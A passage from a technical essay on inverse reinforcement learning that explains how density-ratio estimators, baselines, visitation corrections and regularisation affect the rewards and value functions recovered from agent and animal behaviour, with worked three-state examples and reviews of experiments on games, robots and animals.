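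A uniformly random policy depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the controller in state 2 has two buttons for going right and one each for staying and going left. Pressing buttons uniformly at random now moves the agent right half the time, and L(2,3) − L(2,2) falls from 0.900 to 0.207. The ratios out of state 2 then imply that V(3) exceeds V(2) by 0.23, while the ratios out of state 3 still imply a gap of 1. No state-only reward fits both sets of ratios, although the agent hasn't changed. The state-only assumption can therefore hold for one baseline but not another, and extra estimates of the same value difference can sometimes reveal when it fails.

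Uchibe calls this a major limitation of the method and writes that its results "severely depend on the choice of the baseline dataset". The proposed solution was to have a learning agent generate the baseline. Uchibe and Doya (2020) did this in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* with a method called ERIL, which repeatedly trains a policy to imitate the expert, compares the expert with the latest policy, and updates the reward.

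If the classifier compares the expert with the learner, the recovered reward changes as the learner does. It reflects only their remaining differences and shrinks to a constant as the learner approaches the expert's behavior. Arenz and Neumann (2020) make the related point in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that an adversarial reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid when that policy changes. The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues avoids this by putting the learner's known action probabilities into the classifier, so the learned function doesn't have to represent them. In effect, its baseline is a uniform density over actions, which has the drawbacks described above.

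Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification*, use no comparison trajectories. They combine Uchibe's method with one-class classification, which learns to recognise a category from examples of that category alone. On a simulated two-legged walker, their method produced a more expert-like gait than Uchibe's. This is evidence about imitation, but a good gait doesn't require a correct reward. Since the identity contains b, some comparison inside the method must replace the missing data, and the recovered q is relative to that comparison, whatever it is.

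### Correcting for how often the agent visits each state

Even with a sensible baseline, comparing the two lists directly by training a classifier on pairs (x, y) gives the wrong ratio. The classifier estimates how much more common each pair is in the agent's list, and a pair can be common there just because the agent is often in x.

Write π(x) and b(x) for the shares of recorded steps that start in x. The probability of a pair is the probability of its starting state times the transition probability, so π(x,y) = π(x)π(y|x) and b(x,y) = b(x)b(y|x). Dividing and taking logarithms gives

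ln [π(x,y) / b(x,y)] = ln [π(x) / b(x)] + βL(x,y)

Substituting the identity for L and dividing by β,

(1/β) ln [π(x,y) / b(x,y)] = (1/β) ln [π(x) / b(x)] + q(x) + γV(y) − V(x)

Like q(x), the visitation term, (1/β) ln [π(x)/b(x)], depends only on x. If an observer fits a state reward and a value function to the joint ratio and leaves out the visitation term, the fitted reward can absorb all of it. The fit is just as good, and differences between successors of the same state don't change, so the consistency checks from the last section still pass.

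The error can be larger than the reward. With β = 1, if the agent visits a state four times as often as the baseline does, the state's estimated reward is too high by ln 4, or 1.39, while the true rewards in the three-state example span only 1.10. If both recordings in that example are long enough for the visit frequencies to settle, the estimated rewards are as follows.

| State | Baseline visits | Agent visits | True q | q with the term left out |
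|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.044 | −0.548 | −2.415 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.299 | −0.154 | −0.515 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.657 | 0.552 | 1.385 |

The range of the reward has grown from 1.10 to 3.80. An agent that optimised the last column would go right from state 2 with probability 0.88 instead of 0.64, so this reward produces the wrong behaviour even in the original environment. The bias also once again makes the corridor hard to distinguish from the coffee, since a place looks rewarding just because the agent passes through it every day.

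Averaging exp(βL) over the baseline's steps out of a state shows whether the visitation term was left in. The average must equal 1, because the controlled probabilities sum to 1. If the term was left in, the average is π(x)/b(x), which is 2.30 in state 3.

The cleanest way to remove the visitation term is to make the two visit frequencies equal. For Atari video games, Uchibe took every state in the human players' recordings, chose a random action there and recorded the next state. Both datasets then had the same starting states, so the visitation term was zero. This method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, and Uchibe notes that it isn't always possible in the real world.

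Otherwise, the observer can train another classifier on the starting states alone and subtract its output. Uchibe did this for Reversi, where random players and winning players reach different positions. Any error in the state classifier carries over into the reward, divided by β, so this classifier needs as much care as the main one.

Uchibe and Doya also tested ERIL without its state classifier. On a simulated four-legged robot, removing it made no significant difference. They suggest this was because the expert and learner started from similar states and so visited similar ones, and because the classifier's term doesn't alter the direction of the policy update. On a real robot arm, where the expert started from three poses and the learner from five, the version with the state classifier ended up performing better. Both experiments measured imitation, so neither shows how accurate the recovered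 rewards were. As Uchibe and Doya point out, the method of Fu and colleagues is a special case of ERIL with the state classifier fixed at zero. In that method, the term vanishes only once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

### Estimators

Uchibe and Doya's patent describes four ways to estimate the ratio. Two estimate joint ratios, so they need equal visit frequencies or a correction. The other two estimate the transition densities separately and need neither. Below, z stands for a pair (x, y).

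**Logistic regression** trains a classifier f(z) to tell the agent's pairs from the baseline's by minimising

Σ ln(1 + exp(−f(z))) over the agent's pairs + Σ ln(1 + exp(f(z))) over the baseline's pairs

plus a penalty on large weights. If the lists are equally long, the best f is the log of the joint ratio. If they aren't, as Arenz and Neumann show for classifiers in general, f also contains the log of the ratio of their lengths. The state classifier contains the same offset, so subtracting its output removes it. Without a state classifier, the offset adds the same constant to every state's reward.

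The method fails when a classifier can separate the lists perfectly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves of unit variance centred on m and −m. The true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. If no sample from one curve falls among those from the other, a steeper line always fits better, so the slope grows without limit. With m = 3 and 100 samples from each curve, this happens at least 75% of the time. A weight penalty stops the growth, but then the slope, which sets the scale of the recovered values, depends more on the penalty than on the data. Neural networks may instead stop learning too early. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a classifier that separates images from random noise so easily that its weights practically stop changing before it has learned anything meaningful about images.

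**Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF)** estimates the ratio r(z) itself, as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on some of the agent's data points. It minimises the squared error of the estimate, averaged over the baseline density, plus a penalty:

½ ∫ (r̂(z) − r(z))² b(z) dz + (λ/2)‖α‖²

where α contains the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square leaves one average over the baseline's data, one over the agent's data and a constant. The best weights then have a closed formula, which makes the method fast. The formula can give negative weights, and uLSIF sets these to zero.

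The method's weakness here is that it controls errors in the ratio, while the split needs the ratio's logarithm. In the three-state example, the transition ratio is 1.91 for the move from 2 to 3 and 0.32 for the move from 2 to 1. Overestimating each by 0.1 changes the first logarithm by 0.05 and the second by 0.28. Transitions that the agent avoids therefore get the least reliable log ratios, although they carry as much information about value as the ones it prefers. Far from all the agent's data points, the estimated ratio falls towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity.

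**Least-squares conditional density estimation (LSCDE)** applies the same squared-error idea to a transition density. It estimates π(y|x) by minimising the squared error over next states, averaged over the states the agent visits, and then rescaling the result to integrate to 1. A separate fit to the baseline data gives b(y|x), unless the observer already knows it. This avoids the visitation term but requires learning two whole densities. As Arenz and Neumann note, this is harder than estimating the ratio directly, because the densities determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it. Where the baseline density is small, errors in estimating it also become large errors in the ratio.

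**Gaussian process regression** predicts the next state from the current one, with a bell-shaped distribution for the uncertainty. Fitting it usually means minimising the negative log probability of the observed next states, averaged over the functions that are plausible under the model. It works well with little data if the transitions are bell-shaped. It fails if the system tends to jump either left or right, because a single bell curve puts most of its probability in the middle, where the system seldom goes.

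Uchibe's slides include another version based on the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) explains that KLIEP maximises the average log ratio over samples from the numerator. It constrains the ratio to average 1 over samples from the denominator. One variant models the log ratio as linear in its weights, which suits the identity better than uLSIF's linear model of the ratio itself. But when the ratio is very uneven, a few baseline samples can dominate the constraint.

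### The pendulum comparison

*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* compares the four estimators on a simulated pendulum that a motor swings up and balances. The state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. The experiments varied three things:

- the true cost, which was 1 − cos θ for an angle θ from upright, a quadratic function of angle and velocity, or a bounded version of the quadratic
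- the baseline, which came from a random policy with either bell-shaped torques or a mixture of several bell curves
- the sampling, which either drew starting states uniformly from the whole state space or followed trajectories from a common starting state

The visit frequencies are equal under uniform sampling but generally differ when the data come from trajectories. Each list contained 300 transitions. After estimating the log ratio, each method fitted the cost and value function by regularised least squares. The comparison methods were two versions of OptV (Dvijotham and Todorov's direct-likelihood algorithm), one estimating the baseline with LSCDE and the other with a Gaussian process. The score was the normalised squared error of the recovered cost on test states.

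All four ratio methods beat both versions of OptV in every setting. Logistic regression did best, but it did not differ significantly from uLSIF or LSCDE. The Gaussian process did much worse when the baseline was a mixture. (The patent's text says that its accuracy "increased" there, but the reason it gives, that a standard Gaussian process can't represent a mixture, only makes sense if the error increased.)

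This modestly supports logistic regression as a default, and the patent reports similar results from logistic regression, LSCDE and uLSIF in a pole-balancing task with human subjects. The comparison is weaker evidence against OptV, because both versions of OptV had to use an estimated baseline and approximate an integral by random sampling. It doesn't show how OptV would do with a known baseline and a small, discrete state space. Because the state had only two dimensions, the comparison is also little evidence of how the estimators would rank on images.

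In the linked-state test, if the simulation advances the angle by velocity times the time step, each angle is a separate class, as each position was for the cart. The data then can't identify the true cost, so the penalties and the choice of basis functions must have helped determine the estimated cost. The ranking applies to the estimators combined with those choices.

### When the two lists barely overlap

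In the linearly solvable model, the agent never makes a transition that the baseline can't, so unlimited baseline recordings from the same starting states would cover all the agent's transitions, but finite recordings may miss some. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing coverage, where one process goes somewhere the other never does, from thin overlap, where the ratio exists but can be arbitrarily large. More data or a better estimator may fix thin overlap. Where coverage is missing, there is no ratio to estimate, but a least-squares fit still returns a number by extrapolating. Capping extreme values makes the calculation more stable but doesn't supply the missing information.

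Too little overlap between the two densities can by itself make the required sample size impractically large. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers typically work well when the KL divergence between the densities is below about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), and it calls a larger gap a density chasm. In a one-dimensional test where the model had the right form, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

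Single transitions are often within this limit. From a given state, the spread of βL is βγ times the spread of V among the possible next states, which is small if each step changes little. In the three-state example, the divergence out of state 2 is only 0.22 nats. Whole trajectories are much worse. Chen and colleagues show that the mean square of the ratio can grow exponentially with length. If each step multiplies it by 1.4, 20 steps multiply it by more than 800. The identity needs only single transitions, so estimating the ratio for a whole trajectory is unnecessary.

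The bigger gap is usually between the states the baseline visits and those the agent visits. Uchibe found that a random player explored the Atari games poorly because its games ended early, so it would rarely see the positions a skilled player reaches. Taking random actions from the agent's own states closes this gap and also removes the visitation term. An observer with a suitable simulator should probably try that before the more elaborate estimators.

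Most of those estimators bridge the two distributions with intermediate ones. Telescoping constructs a series of intermediate distributions, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair and adds up the log ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on one pair but then applied to points from the original two distributions, which may be quite unlike its training data. It proposes a single classifier with several categories instead. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) raises the same objection to bridging methods more generally, and adds that the points of interest may be far from both original distributions.

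Another approach makes the bridge continuous. A neural network learns how fast the log density changes along a path from one distribution to the other, and integrating that rate gives the log ratio. The integration usually takes many runs of the network for each point. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses functions of time whose integrals can be calculated beforehand, so one run is enough. On tabular data, this was up to 68 times faster than methods using 75 runs, with competitive accuracy. The paper's analysis assumes that the density stays above a positive constant everywhere along the path, including at both ends, so it does not apply where coverage is missing. The experiments cover estimating densities, divergences and mutual information, and detecting unusual images, so how well the method recovers a reward from transitions is an open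 question.

Changing the denominator stabilizes the ratio only until the observer converts it back to the ordinary one. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides one density by an even mixture of both, which keeps the ratio below 2 however far apart they are. This is useful for comparing generative models, but the identity needs the ordinary ratio, which is s/(2 − s) if s is the relative one. An s of 1.98 gives a log ratio of 4.60 and an s of 1.99 gives 5.29, so a small error in s near 2 becomes a much larger error in the log ratio.

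A quick check can show whether any of this is necessary. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log ratio for samples from each distribution. If the histograms don't overlap, the distributions probably share little support. With transition data, the observer can plot them once for the state classifier and once for the log ratio that remains after subtracting the classifier's output. If only the states are far apart, taking new baseline steps from the agent's states should fix the problem. If the transitions are far apart too, a less random baseline policy may bring them closer, but the recovered q will then be relative to that policy.

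## Fitting the reward and the value function

Once an observer has an estimate of L(x,y), or the recordings to make one, they must find a reward q and a value function V for which q(x) + γV(y) − V(x) matches the estimate. The three main ways to do this differ mostly in how much the observer must know about the baseline. All three take γ as given.

### Least squares on an estimated ratio

The method in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* starts from an estimated log ratio L̂, which can come from any of the estimators in the last section, and treats the identity as a regression. It writes q and V as weighted sums of basis functions, with weights w_q and w_V. In terms of rewards instead of costs, it minimises

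½ Σ [q(x) + γV(y) − V(x) − L̂(x,y)]² + (λ_q/2)‖w_q‖₁ + (λ_V/2)‖w_V‖₂²

where the first sum runs over the agent's recorded transitions and the constants λ_q and λ_V set the strength of the penalties. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the reward weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The patent's reason for it is that experimenters can interpret a sparse reward more easily. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the value weights, which shrinks them all a little and keeps the calculation numerically stable.

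The fit is a convex problem and usually a small one, so most of the work is in estimating the ratio. The observer can also inspect the fit's residuals. In the earlier example with two buttons for going right, least squares would produce a compromise between the conflicting value gaps, and the observer could tell from the nonzero residuals that no state-only reward fits.

Because the sum runs over the agent's transitions, moves that the agent rarely makes have little influence. From state 2 it goes right six times as often as left, so the ratio for going left gets a sixth as much weight as the ratio for going right. This can help when the estimated ratio for a rare move is unreliable, but the value gap between states 1 and 3 depends equally on both ratios.

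### One classifier with the identity built in

LogReg-IRL, the method that Uchibe applied to video games, estimates the ratio and splits it in one step. A classifier receives a transition (x, y) and outputs the log odds that it came from the agent and not from the baseline. The network can only calculate those log odds as

g(x) + βq(x) + γβV(y) − βV(x)

where g(x) is the output of the state classifier described in the last section, which Uchibe trains first and then holds fixed. One subnetwork produces βq and another produces βV, once for x and once for y. Ordinary logistic regression on the two lists of transitions trains both. (The method never separates β from the functions it multiplies.)

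An unrestricted classifier for n states may have to learn up to n² numbers, one for each pair of states. This classifier learns only 2n, a reward and a value for each state, and can represent only log ratios that some state reward explains. As a result, it leaves no residuals that could show whether the state-only assumption is wrong. To test that assumption, an observer could train an unrestricted classifier on the same data and see whether it does better on held-out transitions.

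### Maximum likelihood for the value function

OptV, the algorithm of Dvijotham and Todorov, doesn't estimate a ratio. It assumes that the observer knows b, and it looks for the value function that makes the agent's transitions most likely. In the model, the log probability of moving from x to y is ln b(y|x) + βγV(y) − ln G(x), where G(x) = Σ_y b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) is the normalising total from the original derivation. The first term doesn't involve V. Adding up the others over the data and reversing the sign gives the function to minimise:

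J(V) = Σ_x n_out(x) ln G(x) − βγ Σ_y n_in(y) V(y)

Here n_out(x) counts the recorded departures from x and n_in(y) counts the arrivals at y. Each ln G(x) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex in the exponents, and the second term is linear, so J is convex. It can still be flat in some directions, as on the ring. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried fitting exp(V) directly, but that version isn't convex, and they found it slower and prone to getting stuck in local minima.

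The reward then follows from the Bellman equation, q(x) = V(x) − (1/β) ln G(x).

An observer could instead search over q. The likelihood is convex in q too, at least for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, but evaluating it requires solving for the agent's optimal behaviour at every step of the search. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Dvijotham and Todorov show that it performs this same search with a uniform baseline. In their tests, the method was about 20 times slower than OptV.

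OptV is harder to use in continuous spaces because G(x) is an integral over all possible next states, and the optimiser has to recalculate it for every recorded x each time V changes. Dvijotham and Todorov replaced the integral with a sum over a grid around the expected next state, but they acknowledge that this isn't feasible when the state has many dimensions. For bell-shaped baselines, they suggest cubature formulas, which approximate the integral from a few well-chosen points.

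LogReg-IRL avoids computing the integral by treating it as another unknown. Since (1/β) ln G(x) equals V(x) − q(x), leaving q(x) free also leaves G(x) free, and the baseline samples supply what OptV would have calculated from b. The least-squares method does the same. Neither method forces the fitted functions to satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so the check from the last section is worth repeating on them. When computed from the fitted q and V, exp(βL) should average 1 over the baseline's steps out of each state.

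### OptV on grids and pendulums

Dvijotham and Todorov tested OptV on grid worlds with obstacles. Each action moved the agent to a chosen neighbouring square with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one of the other neighbours. The grid world is an ordinary decision process, so they approximated it with a linearly solvable one whose baseline was uniform over the possible next squares. OptV received the exact visit frequencies under the optimal policy, which is equivalent to unlimited data. The inferred policy had a cost 6% higher than the optimal policy on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% higher on a grid of size 40. OptV was faster than three earlier algorithms at every grid size, and its value function was very similar to the true one.

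The discount factor in these tests was 0.5, so a reward two steps away had a quarter of its full weight. Under such heavy discounting, values resemble rewards more than usual, which makes the two easier to separate than they would be for an agent that discounts less.

On a simulated pendulum with a 70-by-70 grid of states, again with exact transition probabilities, OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06. Two earlier imitation algorithms, which had to choose from a limited set of actions, had average costs of 41.15 and 57.21.

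It did much worse with finite data. For a pendulum that had to swing at constant speed, like a metronome, Dvijotham and Todorov gave the algorithm 12,000 transitions. The estimated value function was poor when it had a separate number for each state, but quite accurate when it was built from ten bell-shaped basis functions that could move and change shape during fitting. The problem is no longer convex once the basis functions can move, so they chose starting positions by clustering the data. Some of the accuracy probably came from the choice of basis functions. As with the cart, the data leave an arbitrary function of position undetermined, and ten smooth bumps can represent few such functions.

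### How errors in the value function reach the reward

Whichever method produces V, its errors carry over into q. Suppose the estimate of V(x) is too high by δ(x). For small errors, the Bellman equation gives

error in q(x) ≈ δ(x) − γ Σ_y π(y|x) δ(y)

so the reward is wrong by the error in the current state minus the discounted average error in the states that follow. An error that is the same everywhere almost cancels, leaving (1 − γ)δ. An error in a single state passes on nearly in full unless the agent tends to stay there, and it also affects the rewards of the states that lead to it. In the three-state example, raising V(2) from 1 to 1.1 changes the three rewards by −0.065, 0.076 and −0.027.

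These errors matter more for agents that look far ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a value of 100, so a 1% error in one state's value can be as large as the reward. A value function can therefore look accurate on a plot while the reward calculated from it is mostly noise.

| | Least squares | LogReg-IRL | OptV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline information | Samples, or a separate estimate of b | Samples | A model of b |
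| Functions fitted | q and V | q and V | V only |
| Main computing cost | Estimating the ratio | Training the classifier | Calculating G(x) repeatedly |
| Other errors that enter q | Errors in the log ratio | Errors in both classifiers | Errors in the assumed b |

A coarse set of features for V produces a coarse reward. Ha and Choi (2016), in *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, applied OptV to a robot in a building of 25 rooms, arranged in five groups of five and divided into 2,500 states. Their features came from the baseline dynamics, and each covered a patch of states that the robot drifts between. With 421 features, the value and cost functions were close to the truth. With 25, the recovered cost still showed which groups of rooms the robot preferred, but with some error. These tests used exact visit frequencies, but Ha and Choi note that real recordings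 are usually too sparse to determine V over the whole state space, which is why they wanted fewer features.

### When the penalty picks the reward

When the data don't determine the split between reward and value function, it depends on the penalties and the choice of functions. In the ring of four states, for example, suppose the true reward is 1 in state 0 and zero elsewhere, and the observer fits exact log ratios by least squares with one weight per state. Because the ring has two classes, the observer can add any number to the rewards of both even states and a separately chosen number to the rewards of both odd states, then adjust the values to keep the fit perfect.

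The L1 penalty favours leaving the odd states at zero but doesn't determine e, because the sum of absolute rewards, |1 + e| + |e|, equals 1 for every e between −1 and 0. An agent that likes state 0 therefore has the same L1 penalty as one that equally dislikes state 2. If the L2 penalty on V is much weaker than the L1 penalty, and both are weak enough not to disturb the fit, the L2 penalty selects e = −0.60. The method then reports a reward of 0.40 in state 0 and −0.60 in state 2. An observer might conclude that the agent is mainly avoiding state 2, when it is indifferent between states 1, 2 and 3.

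Cross-validation chooses penalties by how well the fit predicts data held back from training. It can't distinguish between the tied rewards, because they all predict the same behaviour in the original environment and so get the same score. If the observer used an L1 penalty and got a sparse reward, the agent may have few goals, or the penalty alone may have made the reward sparse.

Bayesian methods raise the same issue through their priors. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (Schafer, Wikle and Hooten, 2020) puts a bell-shaped prior on the weights of the value function and tests the method on simulated animals that try to head in the same direction as their neighbours. The estimated costs generally matched the true ones. But the simulation contained no transitions into four of the 36 states, where an animal faces almost the opposite way from its group,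 so the estimates there came from the prior and the basis functions. One version produced a spike at 180°. Schafer and colleagues think this may be partly because they defined the basis functions on a line, where −180° and 180° are far apart, instead of on a circle.

It is harder to see which solutions a neural network tends toward. Uchibe's Reversi experiment is a likely case, because a Reversi board gains a disc with every move. The number of discs acts as a clock, like the day of the week in the earlier example, and apart from occasional passes, positions with different numbers of discs belong to different classes. We therefore can't tell from the game records whether a player prefers the late game to the early game. If the fitted reward is higher at one stage than at another, the difference may well come from the network's architecture, its initial weights or the weight penalty.

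Another option is to make the choice explicit, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does for agents that choose actions. It keeps the modular design of the least-squares method: a classifier estimates the policy, and regressions then solve a linear Bellman equation. To select one reward, the observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state, for example by giving a do-nothing action a reward of zero. The paper's error bounds separate the error in the policy from the error in solving the Bellman equation. The observer's condition may be wrong, but other people can see and dispute it more easily than a regularisation constant.

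### Swapping the estimates in and out of games

Uchibe trained new players with different combinations of the estimated reward and value function, which comes closer than most experiments to testing the two parts separately. The reward was either the game's own or the estimated q. The player's value network started either from the estimated V or from zero. Training could change the value network but not the reward.

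The Atari tests used 1.5 million frames recorded from three people playing Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In all six games, training worked best with the game's own reward and the estimated V as a starting point. Agents trained this way learned significantly faster than agents trained the standard way, with the same reward but starting from zero. Agents trained on the estimated reward finished with lower scores than those trained on the game's reward, which Uchibe attributes to the humans not playing optimally. Even so, agents trained with both the estimated reward and the estimated V slightly outscored the humans in Enduro and Seaquest.

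In Reversi, the expert data came from the winners of games between three fixed programs, with 100,000 transitions in each list. The player trained with the estimated reward and the estimated V learned fastest and won most often. The player trained with the game's own reward and the estimated V eventually beat all the fixed opponents, but needed about 30,000 games to overtake the two stronger programs and 55,000 to overtake a player that directly copied the expert data. Estimating the reward took about 4.5 hours with LogReg-IRL and 38.5 hours with a model-based maximum-entropy method, which has to solve for optimal play repeatedly. Players trained on the two methods' rewards performed about equally well. A sampling-based maximum-entropy method took only 1.7 hours, but its results were slightly worse in Reversi and extremely poor on Atari.

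Initializing the value network with the estimated V sped up learning in both settings, with either reward, and this was the most consistent result. Uchibe notes that this is essentially equivalent to adding the shaping term γV(y) − V(x) to the reward. The best Atari players therefore learned from the true reward plus shaping taken from human play, so their success is not evidence about q.

The estimated reward's success in Reversi is better evidence, but it has another explanation. The game's own reward arrives only at the end, while the estimated reward gives feedback on every move, and Uchibe suggests that this is why it worked better. A q that wrongly included part of the value function would also give feedback on every move. In the original game, that error could speed up learning without changing the best policy, so a bad split might even score better in these tests. None of the experiments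 changed the game's rules or controls.

### Replacing the baseline with the learner

In entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL), Uchibe and Doya's method with the learner as the baseline, the expert collects a state reward and a bonus for randomness, weighted by 1/κ, and pays a KL penalty for departing from the learner's current policy, weighted by 1/η. If π_E(u|x) and π_L(u|x) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner choose action u, then

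(1/β) ln [π_E(u|x) / π_L(u|x)] = q(x) − (1/κ) ln π_L(u|x) + γE[V(y)] − V(x)

where β = κη/(κ + η) and E is the average over next states.

Each round has two steps. The inverse step updates q and V by training a state classifier and then a second classifier with this equation built in. The forward step holds q fixed and updates V again while improving the learner's policy. The two steps share one value network, so each starts from the other's latest estimate of V.

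With the randomness bonus, q need not be constant when the learner matches the expert. The left-hand side is then zero, and the equation becomes q(x) = (1/κ) ln π_E(u|x) − γE[V(y)] + V(x), which is the reward of an agent whose baseline is uniform over actions. If κ is infinite, the method reduces to LogReg-IRL with the learner as the baseline, and the reward shrinks to a constant, as described in the last section.

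On six simulated robots, ERIL needed fewer interactions with the environment than five other imitation methods. Uchibe and Doya then tested variants of it on the four-legged robot. When the forward step had its own value network and learned from q alone, it took longer to reach the same performance. When it learned from q(x) + γV(y) − V(x) instead, it did not differ significantly from the full method. This agrees with the Atari result that the value terms shorten training. The expert and the learner had the same body and the same physics in these tests, as the method assumes. Uchibe and Doya note that this assumption fails when a humanoid robot learns from a human, unless the human guides the robot's limbs by hand.

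### Worms, fish and mice

Biologists often want to know an animal's goals for their own sake, so separating reward from value can matter more to them than imitating the animal's behavior. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied how the nematode *C. elegans* moves on a plate that is warmer at one end. They placed worms raised at 20°C on plates with three different temperature ranges and tracked them for an hour. They defined the state as the temperature T at the worm's position and its rate of change dT, since a worm has no map of the plate. For the baseline, they assumed that a worm keeps moving in roughly the same direction, so that dT stays about the same and T changes accordingly, both with bell-shaped noise.

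They fitted V with OptV plus a smoothness penalty, λ Σ (V(s) − V(s′))² over neighbouring states s and s′, which they call essential for a stable estimate. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the squared error on test data by 88.1%. For the real worms, they chose λ and the two noise widths by cross-validation. Without the noise in T, each temperature would be a separate class, like the cart's positions. The noise links the classes, but if it is small, the links are weak and the smoothness penalty strongly influences the split between reward and value.

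In well-fed worms, the value function peaked at 20°C with no change in temperature. Warming was valuable when the worm was too cold, and cooling was valuable when it was too warm. Starved worms avoided 20°C, and their value function depended on the temperature but not on whether it was rising or falling. The dependence on changes in temperature also disappeared in worms without AFD, a pair of heat-sensing neurons known to respond to such changes.

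These conclusions are about value, and the worm may value warming only because it leads to 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated a reward function for fed worms, but they based their interpretation mainly on exp(V). That is reasonable for studying how a worm navigates, because V summarizes its strategy on the plate. It would be riskier to use V to predict what the worm would do if warming no longer led to 20°C.

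Schafer and colleagues applied their Bayesian method to 26 films of guppies, each showing ten fish crossing a tank with a shelter in one corner. The state combined a fish's angle to the group's average heading with its angle to the shelter. They concluded that the fish value moving together more than moving towards shelter.

Their first baseline made every state equally likely to follow every other. G(x) is then the same for all x, so q(x) equals V(x) minus a constant, which leaves nothing to separate. The agent's next move also doesn't depend on its current state, so the fitted value function is just a smoothed logarithm of how often the fish were in each state. The conclusion therefore means only that the fish were aligned with each other more often than with the shelter. A random-walk baseline with a standard deviation of 90° gave similar results. But the films ran at ten frames a second,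 and this walk often turns more than 90° between frames, so the agreement is weak evidence that a baseline closer to how fish swim would give the same results.

More recent animal studies mostly use models in which the animal chooses actions and switches between goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) builds on an algorithm that calculates the reward in closed form when the transition probabilities are known. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) studies ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, where water was available at one end at most once every 90 seconds. It explains their movements with three goals (finding water, going home and exploring) and predicts held-out behaviour better than an earlier method (log-likelihood −0.65 against −0.73). This comparison is evidence about the policy but doesn't show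 whether the three reward maps are right.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests the rewards more directly by comparing inferred reward maps for a labyrinth with a reference map whose rewards were placed by hand. Its method's maps correlate better with the reference than those of an established inverse method. This is useful evidence if the experimenters were right about what the animals wanted.

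The same approach can work for a neural network instead of an animal. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treat each neuron as an agent that decides whether to fire, with its own average firing rate as the baseline. When the network has no outside input, the reward of a network state is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the neurons' log ratios. Each ratio divides the probability of the neuron's current state given the other neurons by the average probability of that state. With outside input there is no such formula, and they fit the reward by maximum likelihood.

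Chalk and colleagues simulated eight neurons optimised to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for the other. The inferred reward correctly took two values, although the method hadn't assumed this. They then used this reward to predict how the neurons would respond if one input became rarer or a cell died, and the predictions became more accurate with more data. Unlike the game experiments, this test used the reward under changed dynamics. The test was easy, though, because the simulated network optimised the objective that the method assumes.

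## Setting the discount factor, scale and constant

The fitting methods all take γ as given, but an observer seldom knows how heavily an agent discounts the future. Researchers often just assume a value, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. They can't use the log ratios to correct a bad assumption, because every positive discount factor fits the ratios equally well.

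To see this, suppose q and V reproduce the log ratios with the true discount factor γ, and an observer assumes γ′ instead. Let

V′(x) = (γ/γ′) V(x)

q′(x) = q(x) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(x)

Then γ′V′(y) = γV(y) and q′(x) − V′(x) = q(x) − V(x), so the new pair gives the same L(x,y) for every transition. It also satisfies the Bellman equation for γ′, as does any pair that reproduces the log ratios.

An unknown γ therefore adds one more free number to those from the class count. If the observer's γ′ is too low, part of the value function moves into the reward. (Zero is excluded because an agent with γ = 0 and a state-only reward never departs from the baseline.)

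Every row below reproduces the seven log ratios exactly for the three-state line, where the true γ is 0.9. The last column gives predictions for a new environment, where the line is rearranged so that state 1 is between states 2 and 3. An agent in state 2 must now cross state 1, which has the lowest reward, to reach state 3.

| Assumed γ | Value function | State rewards | Predicted probability of moving from 2 to 1 |
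|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1.8, 3.6 | −0.548, 0.646, 2.152 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 (true) | 0, 1, 2 | −0.548, −0.154, 0.552 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0, 0.909, 1.818 | −0.548, −0.245, 0.370 | 0.58 |

The real agent makes that move more often than the baseline probability of 0.5, but an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.5 would expect the agent to avoid it. State 2 used to be valuable because it was next to state 3, and the observer has mistaken some of that value for a reward that state 2 still gives.

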